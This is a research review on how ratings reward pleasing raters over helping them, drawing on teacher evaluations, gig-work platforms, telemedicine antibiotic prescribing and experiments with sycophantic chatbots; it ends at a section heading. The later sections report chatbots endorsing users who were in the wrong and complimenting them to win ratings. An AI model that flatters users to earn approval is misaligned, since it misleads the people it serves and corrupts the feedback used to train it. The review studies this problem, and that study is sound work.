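Braga and colleagues propose an explanation for why some students rate better teaching lower, without assuming that those students are vain or judge badly. In their model, teachers either drill students for the exam or teach for understanding, which works only if students make an effort. Students rate a course by the value of their grade minus the effort it took. Suppose drilling gets everyone a grade worth 6 with no effort. Teaching for understanding gets everyone a grade worth 10, but the effort counts as 5 for a weak student and 3 for a strong one. The weak student then values that course at 5 and prefers drilling, despite the lower grade, while the strong student values it at 7 and prefers it to drilling.

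Two other findings fit this account. Ratings agreed more closely with later results in classes where many students had scored well on the admission test. Students also gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days, although the questionnaire covered the whole term and they filled it in before that day's lecture. The weather can't have changed the teaching they were rating, so their mood must have affected their answers.

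### When learning feels like failing

The students in that model know how much they are learning and dislike the work, whereas students in a Harvard experiment misjudged how much they had learned. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, randomly divided physics students into two groups for two class meetings. In the first meeting, one group heard a polished lecture on static equilibrium. The other group got the same handouts and solutions but attempted each problem in small groups before seeing how to solve it. In the next meeting, on fluids, the groups swapped methods, so all 149 students experienced both.

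At the end of each class, the students rated how much they had learned, then took a twelve-question test. They scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active classes than after the lectures, but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. After the lectures, they were also more likely to say they would like all their physics classes taught that way.

The main cause was probably how smoothly the lectures ran. Deslauriers and colleagues interviewed 17 of the students. Fifteen described the active classes as disjointed compared with the lecture, and 14 mentioned frustration or confusion. Struggling with a problem makes people aware of what they don't understand, while a clear solution on the board can make the same problem look easy. Students who already knew more physics judged their own learning somewhat better, which suggests that the others relied on how fluent the class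 felt because they had little else to judge by.

A single lecture is limited evidence about a whole course. The students took the test minutes after the teaching, and they had spent eleven weeks in a class taught mostly by lecture, with some interactive questions. But a survey reported in *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* found a similar tendency among other students over a full course. In classes with little group activity, 77% of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot of it. Students were not randomly assigned to those classes, so this is weaker evidence than the Harvard experiment.

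The effect doesn't always appear. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* describes a similar randomised trial in which medical students felt they had learned *more* in the active sessions. They had all finished a bachelor's degree and a year of medical school, and according to the article, such advanced students may be better judges of their own learning. The subject was also different, so experience may not be the reason.

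It may also be possible to teach people about the illusion. In a later course, the instructor gave a 20-minute talk early in the semester about the gap between how much students feel they learn and how much they actually learn. In a survey at the end of the semester, 75% of respondents said the talk had made them more favourable toward active learning. However, Deslauriers and colleagues had no comparison group that missed the talk, and students may have told the instructor what he hoped to hear.

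### Whether higher grades buy better ratings

Teachers' grading had little influence on the results of the studies described so far. The Academy's professors couldn't favour their own students when grading, and Bocconi's students filled in the questionnaires before the exam. Elsewhere, teachers set their own grading standards, and courses with higher grades generally get higher ratings.

Higher grades may go with higher ratings because good teachers' students learn more, deserve better grades and have good reason to rate the teacher highly, without any lenient grading. In *Grading Leniency Is a Removable Contaminant of Student Ratings*, Greenwald and Gillmore compared this explanation with the theory that students reward lenient grading, and with three other theories. Two of those three credit the students' own motivation, and the third holds that students take a good grade as evidence of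 a good course. Greenwald and Gillmore then looked for patterns in University of Washington ratings that would distinguish the theories.

Within the same class, students who expected higher grades rated the teacher more highly than their classmates did. They all had the same teacher, so differences in teaching quality between courses can't explain this. How high the expected grade was compared with the student's usual grades also mattered more than how high it was in absolute terms, so a student used to Cs is apparently more grateful for a B than one used to As.

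Greenwald and Gillmore also persuaded about a hundred instructors to add questions to the form about the legibility of their handwriting, the audibility of their voice and the quality of the classroom's equipment. Within a class, students who expected better grades gave higher ratings on all three. Motivated students may sit at the front, where they can see and hear better, but that wouldn't explain their higher ratings of the equipment.

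Students also reported working less in high-grading courses than in others. If the high grades came from more learning, they should have reported working at least as hard. Lenient marking is the simplest explanation, because students can study less when a good grade is likely.

Together these patterns make it hard to believe that good teaching is the whole explanation, though it may still play a part. Greenwald and Gillmore think ratings contain some valid information about teaching. They estimate that a teacher who moved from grading one standard deviation below the university's average to one above it would rise from the 31st to the 69th percentile in ratings, with nothing else about the course changed. This estimate assumes that the correlation is causal. Herbert Marsh and Lawrence Roche objected to that assumption and pointed out that the data contain students' expected grades, not how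 lenient the marking was. A student may expect a high grade because the teacher is generous or because the student is doing well.

Following the same students over time helps with some of this. Stroebe describes a 1975 study in which students rated a course after the first session and again in the last, before the exam. Ratings rose among students whose grade expectations had improved and fell substantially among those whose expectations had worsened. A 2006 study of 499 business students found the same pattern between weeks 10 and 16. But a student who stops following the course halfway through might lower both their expected grade and their rating because the explanations had stopped helping.

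Valen Johnson, a statistician who studied grading at Duke University, had some first-year students rate their courses before and after they received their final grades. The teaching was over by the time grades came out, so a change in rating was more likely to come from the grade. In *Grade Inflation* (2003), Johnson reports that ratings tended to rise or fall with the grade.

The strongest evidence comes from Wellesley College in Massachusetts, which ruled in 2004 that average grades in most introductory and intermediate courses should not exceed a B+. Most humanities and social science departments had to lower their grades, while economics and the sciences already graded strictly enough. *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014) compares the two groups and finds that students' ratings of professors and enrolment both fell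 in the departments that had to grade more strictly, relative to the other departments.

Wellesley imposed the change on whole departments, so a sudden decline in teaching is an unlikely explanation for the lower ratings. But some of the drop may reflect irritation at losing an advantage that earlier students had, and the students who stayed away might have given different ratings from those who enrolled. The evidence is still fairly convincing that taking away high grades lowers teachers' ratings, though a teacher who quietly becomes more generous may gain a different amount from what these teachers lost.

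### Whether ratings make teachers lenient

Teachers may mark generously out of kindness, to avoid arguments about grades, or because everyone else in the department does, rather than because students rate them. Stroebe nevertheless thinks ratings are a major cause, and sets out a process model to explain how.

Many students like good grades and would prefer not to work too hard, so they choose easy courses and give the teachers of those courses good ratings. Administrators use the ratings to decide promotions and pay rises, which gives teachers a reason to demand less and mark more generously. The incentive is stronger where a department sets a high standard, for instance by expecting everyone to score above the department's average. Not everyone can, so teachers who want to be safe have to outscore colleagues who are trying to do the same. Over time, this raises grades and makes teaching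 worse.

Stroebe offers this model as a solution to what he calls the great paradox of American university education. Average grades have risen for decades, while students now spend less time studying and, by some measures, gain less in critical thinking and writing. The model would produce all of these trends, and student evaluations became nearly universal during the same period. But universities changed in many other ways over those decades, including who attends and what they pay, so the timing alone is weak evidence about the cause.

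Stroebe organises the rest of the evidence around four propositions: students reward good grades, they reward easy courses, they choose courses that promise good grades, and teachers want good ratings. All four could be true even if no teacher ever changed a mark to please anyone. They describe a motive for lenient grading, but not how many teachers act on it or by how much they raise grades, and the model depends most on those facts. Kotchen and Love's formal model has the same limitation, since it derives how a professor would respond to a heavier weight on evaluations but includes no observations of professors doing so.

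In an earlier article, *Why Good Teaching Evaluations May Reward Bad Teaching*, Stroebe also cited the finding that highly rated teachers' students do worse in later courses. He considered this more consistent with lenient grading than with effective teaching. The finding probably does count against effective teaching, but it is poor evidence of lenient grading, because the same pattern appeared in calculus at the Academy, where professors had no way to be lenient. Something else about their teaching pleased students, such as close preparation for the exam.

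A direct test would compare the same teachers' marking when more and less depends on their ratings. A university might raise the weight of evaluations in one faculty and leave it unchanged in another. Researchers could also compare teachers' marking before and after tenure, since tenured teachers have less to fear from a bad rating, but they are also older, may teach more advanced courses, and face less pressure to publish. In both cases, a second marker who didn't know the teacher would have to grade some of the same work, because a rise in grades could otherwise mean that the students had improved.

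Ratings could also raise grades through selection, if colleges keep their best-rated lecturers and those lecturers were already generous markers. A study that tested only whether teachers soften their marks would not detect this.

### An experiment with cookies

Ingratiation can raise ratings much faster than generous marking, which also leaves a record. Hessler, Pöpping and colleagues (2018), in *Availability of cookies during an academic course session affects evaluation of teaching*, randomly divided 118 medical students into 20 small groups for a session on emergency medicine. Ten groups were given 500 grams of chocolate cookies and ten were not. The same teachers taught all the groups, using the same material.

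Students in the groups given cookies rated the teachers about 0.7 standard deviations higher. They also rated the course material higher, although the cookies were very unlikely to have improved it. Similarly, hopes of a good grade seemed to raise University of Washington students' ratings of the classroom equipment. People who are pleased with one part of a course tend to rate the rest more generously.

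The experiment has a great advantage over the evidence on grades, because the researchers decided who got the cookies. But it had only 20 groups, and students in the same group influence one another, so it is a smaller experiment than the number of students suggests. The teachers could presumably see the cookies and may have been a little more cheerful in those sessions. The experiment also covered only one session, with the questionnaire straight afterwards. Someone who brings cookies every week might benefit less from them, or might become known for it.

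The trial shows that a small favour can raise ratings, but not that teachers commonly hand out food for that purpose. As with the research on grades, it is easier to show that teachers are rewarded for pleasing students than that they respond to the reward.

### Students and chatbot users as raters

A student who asks a chatbot about a flawed proof is in much the same position as the physics students at Harvard. The chatbot could write out a corrected proof, or it could point to the circular step and ask the student to try again. The full proof is easier to follow and will probably feel more instructive. If the student learns more from trying again, a rating given on the spot may favour the less helpful reply, even though neither reply flatters the student. Nie and colleagues' finding that users tend to reward final answers rather than clarifying questions would fit with this, though they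 measured thumbs ratings, not learning.

When the assistant judges the proof, it is doing something closer to grading. The Washington and Wellesley findings suggest that people rate whoever judges them partly by how favourable the judgement is. But users may be less grateful for a chatbot's praise than students are for an A, which has practical value because employers and graduate schools will see it. On the other hand, the assistant's judgement is part of the answer the user is rating, whereas students usually rate a course before they know their final grade.

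Unlike students, paid annotators have no grade at stake when they compare two replies to somebody else's proof, so gratitude should affect their ratings less. A smooth explanation could still mislead them, particularly if they don't know the subject. Bocconi classes with stronger students and Harvard students who knew more physics came closer to rating what helped them, which gives developers some reason to prefer annotators with relevant expertise.

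None of these effect sizes applies directly to AI training. The Bocconi figure of half a standard deviation describes how teachers' ratings differ. The effect of raters' preferences on a chatbot also depends on the starting model and on how strongly training optimises for those preferences.

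## Interviews and marketplace records from gig work

The university studies show that pleasing students can raise a teacher's ratings, but they contain little evidence that teachers try to please students for this reason. Gig workers, who find short jobs through apps and websites, openly describe trying to please customers for better ratings. They also depend more on ratings than teachers do. A dean may ignore a lecturer's end-of-term evaluations, but a ride-hailing app recalculates a driver's average after every rating and uses it to help decide who gets the next passenger.

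### What rated workers do

Cameron and Rahman (2022), in *Expanding the Locus of Resistance*, studied two large platforms, which they gave the pseudonyms RideHail and FindWork. Cameron drove for RideHail and held 107 interviews with 63 of its drivers. Rahman worked and hired on FindWork, a site for freelancers, and interviewed 59 freelancers and 18 customers. He also read the messages from 200 projects that the company had picked at random. FindWork's customers can sort freelancers by rating. RideHail averages a driver's last 500 ratings and may remove drivers whose average falls too low.

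Some drivers offered gum, opened the car door and complimented their passengers. One kept the car spotless and carried cold water, but credited an unbroken run of five-star ratings mostly to the conversation and the music. A clean car is good service, while a compliment is closer to ingratiation, and a driver's own account can't show which of them led to the high ratings.

Other workers tried to avoid customers who might rate them badly. RideHail drivers phoned passengers before pickup, supposedly to confirm a detail, and cancelled if the passenger sounded rude. One driver cancelled after learning by message that the passenger was in a rush, because he expected the passenger to take off stars if he stopped at a yellow light. Cancelling also counts against a driver, but drivers feared an angry passenger's rating more. On FindWork, one freelancer refused to start work without a promise of five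 stars, and another bid very low in return for a guaranteed perfect rating. FindWork forbids such deals, but freelancers assumed that nobody was checking.

Once work had begun, freelancers with happy customers split one project into several contracts, each with its own rating. Those with unhappy customers bargained. One freelancer who couldn't finish an Android app refunded some of the fee and held back the unfinished code. The customer threatened a bad rating, the freelancer refunded more, and the customer finally gave five stars in exchange for the code. Anyone who hired that freelancer because of the rating would not have known that the app didn't work.

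A worker can also avoid a rating by ending the job early. Some drivers cancelled the trip in the app just before reaching the destination, so they lost part of the fare and their insurance cover for the last stretch. One freelancer gave up the pay for 20 hours of work because a customer who pays nothing can't leave a rating.

Wood and Lehdonvirta (2022), in *Platforms disrupting reputation*, heard similar stories in 70 interviews with remote freelancers. Some kept making free revisions until the client was satisfied, according to the University of Bristol's summary of the research, *New international research reveals majority of gig economy workers feel under threat*. Others cancelled the contract and handed over the work for free if the client seemed unhappy. Free revisions give the client better work, which is what platforms want ratings to encourage. Cancelling the contract also gives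 the client free work, but it hides a disappointing job from later clients.

The researchers also analysed surveys of gig workers, in which 67% of 436 workers in the UK and 62% of 430 elsewhere in Europe agreed that "reputational insecurity" is widespread. The term roughly means the fear that unfair ratings will cost people future work. These figures measure worry, and worried workers may work harder, flatter clients, or do nothing differently.

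Workers also manage their feelings for the sake of ratings. Sociologists call this emotional labour, and distinguish deep acting, in which people try to feel the emotion they display, from surface acting, in which they fake it. *Emotional Labor in the Sharing Economy*, by Lutz, Newlands and Fieseler, reviews earlier studies of Uber drivers, who put on a show of calm and confidence and treated small talk as part of the job. Other research links surface acting to burnout. Because drivers rate passengers too, Lutz and colleagues surveyed 207 customers, mostly of Uber and Airbnb, about how often they gave compliments or hid their anger. They conclude that features of the rating system influence how much emotional labour customers do, although it is hard to separate that influence from differences between respondents with a single survey. If both sides are acting, a five-star rating may partly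 reward a pleasant performance.

None of these interviews measures how common a tactic is. Cameron and Rahman recruited roughly half their drivers by taking rides and the rest through advertisements and acquaintances, and some of their most colourful examples come from discussion boards, where people with a trick or a grievance are more likely to post. Cameron and Rahman also had no access to the platforms' software, so the drivers' beliefs about it may be wrong. For instance, some drivers who expected one star from a passenger gave the passenger one star too, hoping the company would disregard both ratings. The interviews do establish that some workers deliberately respond to ratings in ways that have nothing to do with better work.

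### Rising scores and falling standards

Marketplace records can show how far ratings have diverged from satisfaction. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019), in *Reputation Inflation*, analysed about a decade of ratings from an online labour market where employers hire people for remote work such as programming and data entry. It may be the same site as FindWork, since employers score the same six aspects of the work on both. At the start of 2007, 33% of completed contracts earned exactly five stars. By May 2016, 85% did, and the average score had risen from 3.74 to 4.85. Average scores also rose in four other marketplaces, including one for home rentals.

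Higher scores could mean that employers were happier, perhaps because the site had attracted better workers or improved its search tools. They could also mean that employers had lowered their standards, which would be rating inflation. To tell these apart, the researchers needed a second measure of satisfaction that was less likely to inflate.

In April 2013, the platform began asking employers privately whether they would hire the worker again, and promised not to show the answer to the worker or to other employers. About 15% of employers answered "probably not" or "definitely not", although fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of those who said "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave four or more stars. Hardly any employers publicly criticised a worker they had praised in private.

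In June 2014 the platform replaced the question with a private score from 0 to 10. Over the next several months, private scores fell while public scores for the same contracts rose slightly, a pattern that growing satisfaction can't easily explain.

But most of the rise in public scores had happened years earlier, before anyone collected private ones. To cover the whole period, Filippas and colleagues used the comments that employers wrote alongside their scores. They trained a model on 1,492 comments from the earliest quarter to predict a comment's star rating from its words, then applied it to later comments. The actual average rose from 3.96 in that first quarter to 4.86 in early 2016, but the average predicted from the comments reached only 4.25. By this estimate, about 68% of the rise was inflation. The estimate was 57% when they used a model trained on a larger set of later comments.

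Both estimates assume that words of praise kept their meaning. If employers' language had inflated too, the true share would be larger. One employer, for example, described a job as "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development". The estimates could also be too high, because a model trained on early comments might not recognise newer expressions of delight. A simpler comparison avoids that problem. Comments from 2008 and 2015 contained 7,300 pairs of identical sentences. The same sentence came with 0.11 more stars on average in 2015, about half of the overall rise of 0.21 between those years. The three estimates are similar enough to make it likely that at least half of the increase was inflation.

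The scores also became less informative about workers. The share of variation in scores that differences between workers didn't explain rose from 32% in 2007 to 70% in 2016. Filippas and colleagues treat this share as noise, which is reasonable if workers' abilities varied as much in 2016 as in 2007. If workers had become more alike, scores would have distinguished them less even without inflation.

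### Why employers give good scores for bad work

When the platform surveyed employers, some said they feared retaliation and others said they didn't want to harm the worker. A fifth had felt pressure to leave more positive public feedback. Filippas and colleagues put these motives into a simple model in which each job goes either well or badly and the employer gives either a good or a bad score. Being honest is worth b to the employer. A bad score lowers the worker's next wage by an amount Δw, and the employer feels a fraction c of that loss, whether as guilt or through the worker's complaints. After a bad job, the employer gives a good score anyway if

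b ≤ c × Δw

The fraction c varies between employers. c is zero for those who feel no guilt and expect no complaints, so they always report honestly.

Suppose that half of the workers do a good job 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, so 30% of all jobs go badly. A good job is worth 1 to the employer, and wages match the quality employers expect given a worker's last score. If everyone reports honestly, a bad score cuts the worker's next wage by 0.19. Suppose also that honesty is worth 0.05 to an employer and that c is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Any employer with a c above about 0.26 would rather lie after a bad job. As employers begin to lie, good scores mean less and the wage cut shrinks a little, which makes honesty easier for some. The market settles where about a third of bad jobs get a bad score. Only 10% of all scores are bad, down from 30% under full honesty, even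 though the quality of the work hasn't changed.

Filippas and colleagues' written explanation describes something like a spiral, in which bad scores harm workers more as they become rarer, so employers become more reluctant to give them. Their equations don't produce this. In the equations, only dissatisfied employers give bad scores, so a bad score means the same thing however rare it is. Good scores lose value, which narrows the gap between the two. Scores rise gradually because employers start lying only after one of their own jobs has gone badly.

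The upward spiral in ratings probably needs more than two possible scores. A four-star rating is respectable when the average is 3.7 but looks like a warning when the average is 4.9. An employer who thinks the work was fairly good may then have to give five stars to avoid hurting the worker, which pushes the average up again. This is plausible and fits how drivers talk about anything below five stars, but neither the model nor the data test it directly.

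### When private scores became public

In March 2015 the platform announced that it would start showing the private scores to future employers. It would put an average on each worker's profile and update it only after five new ratings, so that workers couldn't tell who had given which score. Workers could now lose jobs because of bad private scores, so the model predicts that employers would give fewer of them.

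Private scores began to rise immediately, while the written comments became no more favourable. Filippas and colleagues estimate that the gap between the private score and the score predicted from the comments widened by about 0.13 points on the ten-point scale. They found almost the same increase when they compared each employer only with their own earlier ratings, so a different mix of employers didn't cause the change. The gap kept growing by roughly 0.01 points a month. At that rate the average private score would reach the top of the scale in about seven years, though public scores had risen more slowly as they neared the top of theirs.

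Filippas and colleagues think guilt explains the rise better than fear of retaliation, because workers couldn't tell which employer had rated them harshly. That seems right for many employers, but workers also had a new reason to ask for good private scores, just as some FindWork freelancers asked for five stars. The guilt and the requests would both have started in the same month, so the data can't separate their effects.

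The 2019 paper concludes that reputation systems "sow the seeds of their own irrelevance". The journal version, *Reputation inflation* (2022), says more cautiously that such systems become less informative in the long run.

### How informative inflated ratings remain

Ratings can help buyers even when nearly all of them are positive. If good sellers get a bad rating in 1% of sales and poor sellers in 10%, most ratings are good for both groups. But after 25 ratings, 78% of the good sellers have no bad ratings, compared with 7% of the poor ones. A buyer who looks at enough ratings can tell the two groups apart fairly well, though they would learn very little from a single rating.

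Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, estimate how quickly ratings reveal a seller's quality on eBay. For a year, they followed sellers who made their first listing in March 2011, and they built a model in which each seller is either high or low quality. Buyers in the model are less willing to report bad experiences than good ones, and more willing to leave a rating when the purchase has taught them something about the seller. They took some of the model's values from a survey of online shoppers and chose the rest to match eBay's records. In their simulations, 25 sales, which bring about 17 ratings, are enough to identify a seller's type correctly with more than 95% probability.

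The 95% figure is probably optimistic, because real sellers don't come in two types and can get better or worse. The model also predicts that when a seller with a good record gets an undeserved bad rating, buyers become less sure of the seller, learn more from their own purchase, and rate more often. Hui and colleagues tested this with bad ratings that buyers had left by mistake and later removed. After such a mistake, other buyers were more likely to leave a rating, as predicted, and were also more likely to leave a negative one.

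The eBay result is consistent with the findings from the labour market. An eBay seller may make dozens of sales a year to people who barely deal with them, while a freelancer may spend months on one project with one client, so the client has more reason to be kind. RideHail drivers fall somewhere in between. Passengers sit in the car with them, but an average of 500 ratings can reveal small differences, which matter when almost everyone scores highly. Filippas and colleagues cite a study of Chicago in early 2017 in which nearly 90% of trips with UberX, Uber's standard service, got five stars.

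An eBay buyer can also usually tell whether the right item arrived in good condition, so a positive rating is some evidence that the buyer benefited, but people who buy expert advice often can't judge how good it was.

### Antibiotics and five stars

Patients rate doctors on video apps much as riders rate drivers, and some patients want antibiotics that won't help them. Viruses cause most colds and similar infections, and antibiotics don't work against viruses. *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) covers 47,695 rated video visits by adults with bronchitis or an upper respiratory infection. It excludes visits with any other diagnosis that might have justified an antibiotic. Patients rated the visit in the app immediately afterward, before they could know how the illness would turn out.

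| What the patient received | Visits | Five-star ratings | One-star ratings | Average stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | 7,074 | 97.7% | 0.1% | 4.97 |
| Another prescription | 29,654 | 95.6% | 0.4% | 4.93 |
| No prescription | 10,967 | 92.4% | 2.4% | 4.83 |

The odds of a five-star rating were about 2.6 times as high with an antibiotic as with no prescription, after adjusting for the diagnosis, the length of the visit and other differences between patients and doctors. Kambam and colleagues wonder whether the difference matters, since more than 92% of patients in every group gave five stars. It hardly matters for an individual patient, but it might for a doctor, because when nearly all doctors average close to five stars, a difference of 0.14 stars could change a doctor's ranking considerably.

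The patients who got antibiotics may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The study also doesn't show that doctors prescribed antibiotics to improve their ratings, although doctors in other surveys have named fear of a poor rating as one reason for overprescribing. The doctors in this study prescribed about 75% fewer antibiotics for upper respiratory infections and 50% fewer for bronchitis than studies of other telemedicine services had found. Their employer had trained them to prescribe appropriately and to explain to patients why an antibiotic wouldn't help, and their ratings were still excellent. An earlier study by Martinez and colleagues, which Kambam and colleagues cite, found a stronger link between antibiotics and satisfaction, and the training may explain some of the difference.

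A 2018 review, *Antibiotic use for acute respiratory tract infections (ARTI) in primary care*, found a similar pattern in ordinary clinics. Patients were less satisfied at practices that prescribed few antibiotics, but more satisfied when they got information and reassurance. So doctors who have the time can regain some of the approval they lose by refusing antibiotics. In the telemedicine study, each extra minute raised the odds of a five-star rating by about 3%, and visits averaged nine minutes.

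The diagnosis also affected the rating. After the adjustments, the odds of five stars were roughly 1.6 times as high for bronchitis as for an upper respiratory infection. Kambam and colleagues suggest that the more serious-sounding name may have made patients feel that the doctor had taken their symptoms seriously. If so, patients gave higher ratings for feeling validated as well as for receiving drugs.

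### Which of these pressures apply to AI

Much of the rating inflation in the labour market seems to come from employers who don't want to damage somebody's livelihood. A chatbot has no livelihood, so people who rate its answers are in much the same position as employers were when their scores stayed private. For the same reason, Filippas and colleagues predict no inflation in ratings of products such as films, and they note that these ratings have lower averages and are more spread out. Votes on Chatbot Arena fit this prediction, since Chen and colleagues found that voters rejected both answers more often in 2024 than in 2023 for the same models.

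Sympathy may not disappear completely. Filippas and colleagues cite a study of a travel website where guests left fewer bad reviews after hotels began replying to them, although the hotels had not improved. The replies may have reminded guests that a person would read their reviews. An assistant that apologises warmly for its mistakes might have a similar effect on some users, particularly those who chat with it as a friend.

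Asking raters to choose between two answers also protects against lenient ratings. A rater who is too kind to both answers still has to pick one, and a reward model trained on such choices learns only from the difference between the two. Separate thumbs-up ratings lack this protection because a lenient user can approve every answer.

Neither of these things protects against ingratiation. A compliment works because the person who hears it enjoys it, whether or not they feel sorry for whoever gave it. A rater may choose one reply over another because it is more flattering. Most of the tactics that freelancers described are not available to an ordinary chatbot, which can't turn away difficult users, offer refunds or cancel a job to avoid a rating. But it can compliment the user in every reply, and it doesn't get tired of being pleasant as a driver might at the end of a shift.

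The antibiotic problem doesn't depend on sympathy for the doctor either. Patients gave lower ratings when they weren't prescribed anything, much as Meta's users seldom sent a heart after a refusal. However, getting a cough medicine or nasal spray was associated with most of the improvement in average rating that was seen with an antibiotic. An assistant that points out the circular step in a student's proof might likewise lose less approval if it also suggests a way to repair it. How much that helps the student would depend on the suggestion. Similarly, some of the cough medicine may have raised doctors' ratings without doing much for patients' coughs.

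## Experiments on how people rate agreeable AI

Chatbots are easier to study than doctors' prescriptions because researchers can instruct one version of a model to agree with people and another to push back, assign participants to a version at random, and compare the ratings. If they also measure an outcome the conversation was meant to improve, they can check whether the higher-rated version helped more.

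In these experiments, people usually rate an agreeable chatbot above one that criticises them, but they don't seem to rate a very agreeable chatbot above a moderately agreeable one.

### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often chatbots side with the user. They gave 11 models about 3,000 requests for personal advice and counted how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. Human advisers did so 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48% higher, apparently meaning percentage points. According to their 2025 preprint of the same title, the human answers came from professional columnists and top-voted replies on Reddit. People who advise strangers in public may be blunter than friends.

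The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. They chose only posts where readers had blamed the writer. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

Three experiments with 2,405 participants tested the effects of this kind of support. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute that forum readers had judged to be their fault, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum readers. In the third, participants chatted about a real conflict of their own with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. The table gives the estimated effect of the supportive version, in points on a seven-point scale.

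| Outcome | Imagined dispute, first experiment (804 people) | Imagined dispute, second experiment (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
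| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, these effects were a 25% increase in people's belief that they were right and a 10% decrease in their willingness to make amends. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of the letters written after a disapproving AI reply and 50% of those written after a supportive one.

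The participants probably didn't realize they were choosing flattery over honesty, since they often described the supportive model as "objective" or "fair". A warmer writing style didn't significantly change the model's influence on their judgement. Participants rated a reply more highly when told that a person had written it, but it influenced them no more than when they thought an AI had written it.

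The evidence that ratings rose while benefit fell is stronger for the imagined disputes than for the real ones, because being less willing to apologise is a harm only if an apology was due. In the imagined disputes, the forum's readers had already decided that one was. Nobody had judged the real conflicts, and according to the preprint the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous ones. Some of those participants may have been in the right, in which case the chatbot's agreement was warranted.

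The experiments also compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral version because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. Without a neutral version, the results can't show how much of the difference in ratings came from the supportive chatbot's agreement and how much from the other chatbot's criticism.

### Thirty decisions with a sycophantic chatbot

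In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether a sycophantic chatbot pushes people further in the direction they already favour. They recruited 1,510 American adults, who each completed ten of thirty decision tasks. In one task, participants had $3 and chose how much to send to a stranger, who would receive double the amount unless the money was lost on the way. Other tasks involved estimating a tax bill, investing money or judging a government policy.

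Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending a lot or little. They made about a third of their decisions without help and another third after talking to an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes. They made the rest after talking to a version instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

Chats with the ordinary chatbot brought the choices of generous and stingy participants 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Without a chat, the two groups' choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart, so the chatbot closed roughly a fifth of the gap. It did so even though it was already sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62% favoured the participant's leaning, which could have reinforced that leaning. In a separate survey of 249 researchers, 82% predicted that participants with opposite leanings would end up further apart.

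Conlon and Schwardmann think this happened because even a biased adviser passes on information. The chatbot still raised opposing considerations and stated facts, and people who expect it to take their side can allow for that bias. Someone who knows that a chatbot agrees with nearly everyone learns little from its agreement but a lot from an objection. Participants who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than the others, which fits this account, though frequent users may differ in other ways.

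There is no correct amount to give a stranger, so moving closer together isn't necessarily an improvement. Tasks with correct answers are better evidence of benefit, and on those the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy only slightly, by 0.12 standard deviations.

With the more sycophantic version, 77% of the considerations favoured the participant's leaning, and the gap barely narrowed. Participants rated this version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also about 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot again, though this last difference could easily be due to chance.

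Extra sycophancy lowered the ratings, as it should, but only slightly. Participants rated GPT-5.2 more useful than the older GPT-4o by 0.18 points, more than twice the drop caused by extra sycophancy. A company looking only at the ratings could easily overlook a change that had removed most of the chatbot's effect on people's choices.

### Agreement compared with neutrality

Cheng and colleagues measured the effects of sycophancy by comparing a supportive AI with a disapproving one, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared talking to a chatbot with deciding alone. A disapproving chatbot could make people more apologetic than they would have been without advice, and a supportive one would then look harmful by comparison even if it had no effect.

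To address this, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built a neutral chatbot and had a second model edit its replies to remove any remaining validation. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or make them worse at considering that person's perspective, compared with a conversation with the neutral one. These outcomes aren't the same as willingness to apologise, but the result suggests that disapproval accounts for some of the difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

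In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. They rated the sycophantic chatbot 0.54 standard deviations higher than the neutral one for emotional support and 0.73 higher for recognising their strengths, but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives.

The researchers then had 500 people talk briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without telling them which was which. Of these people, 54.6% said they would most like to keep talking to the sycophantic one. Those who chose it more often said that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one more often said that it gave the most objective advice. The groups didn't differ reliably in how useful they found the advice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller tilt towards validation in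 existing preference data, and it often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

The kind of problem may also matter. A chatbot asked about a quarrel gets only the user's side, and the user has a personal stake in being right. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, the chatbot had all the relevant facts, and few participants would have felt hurt to learn that they had misjudged a tax bill. The chatbot narrowed the gap about as much in tasks with a moral element, such as sharing money with a stranger, as in the others. But the moral tasks didn't require anyone to admit having treated a friend badly, so personal conflicts could still be different.

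Sycophancy can also do harm on problems with a right answer. Naveed and Fain cite a study in which sycophantic assistants made it harder for novices to correct their misconceptions in a technical task. Conlon and Schwardmann cite *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* as evidence that AI can strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes.

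### Whether liking has a peak

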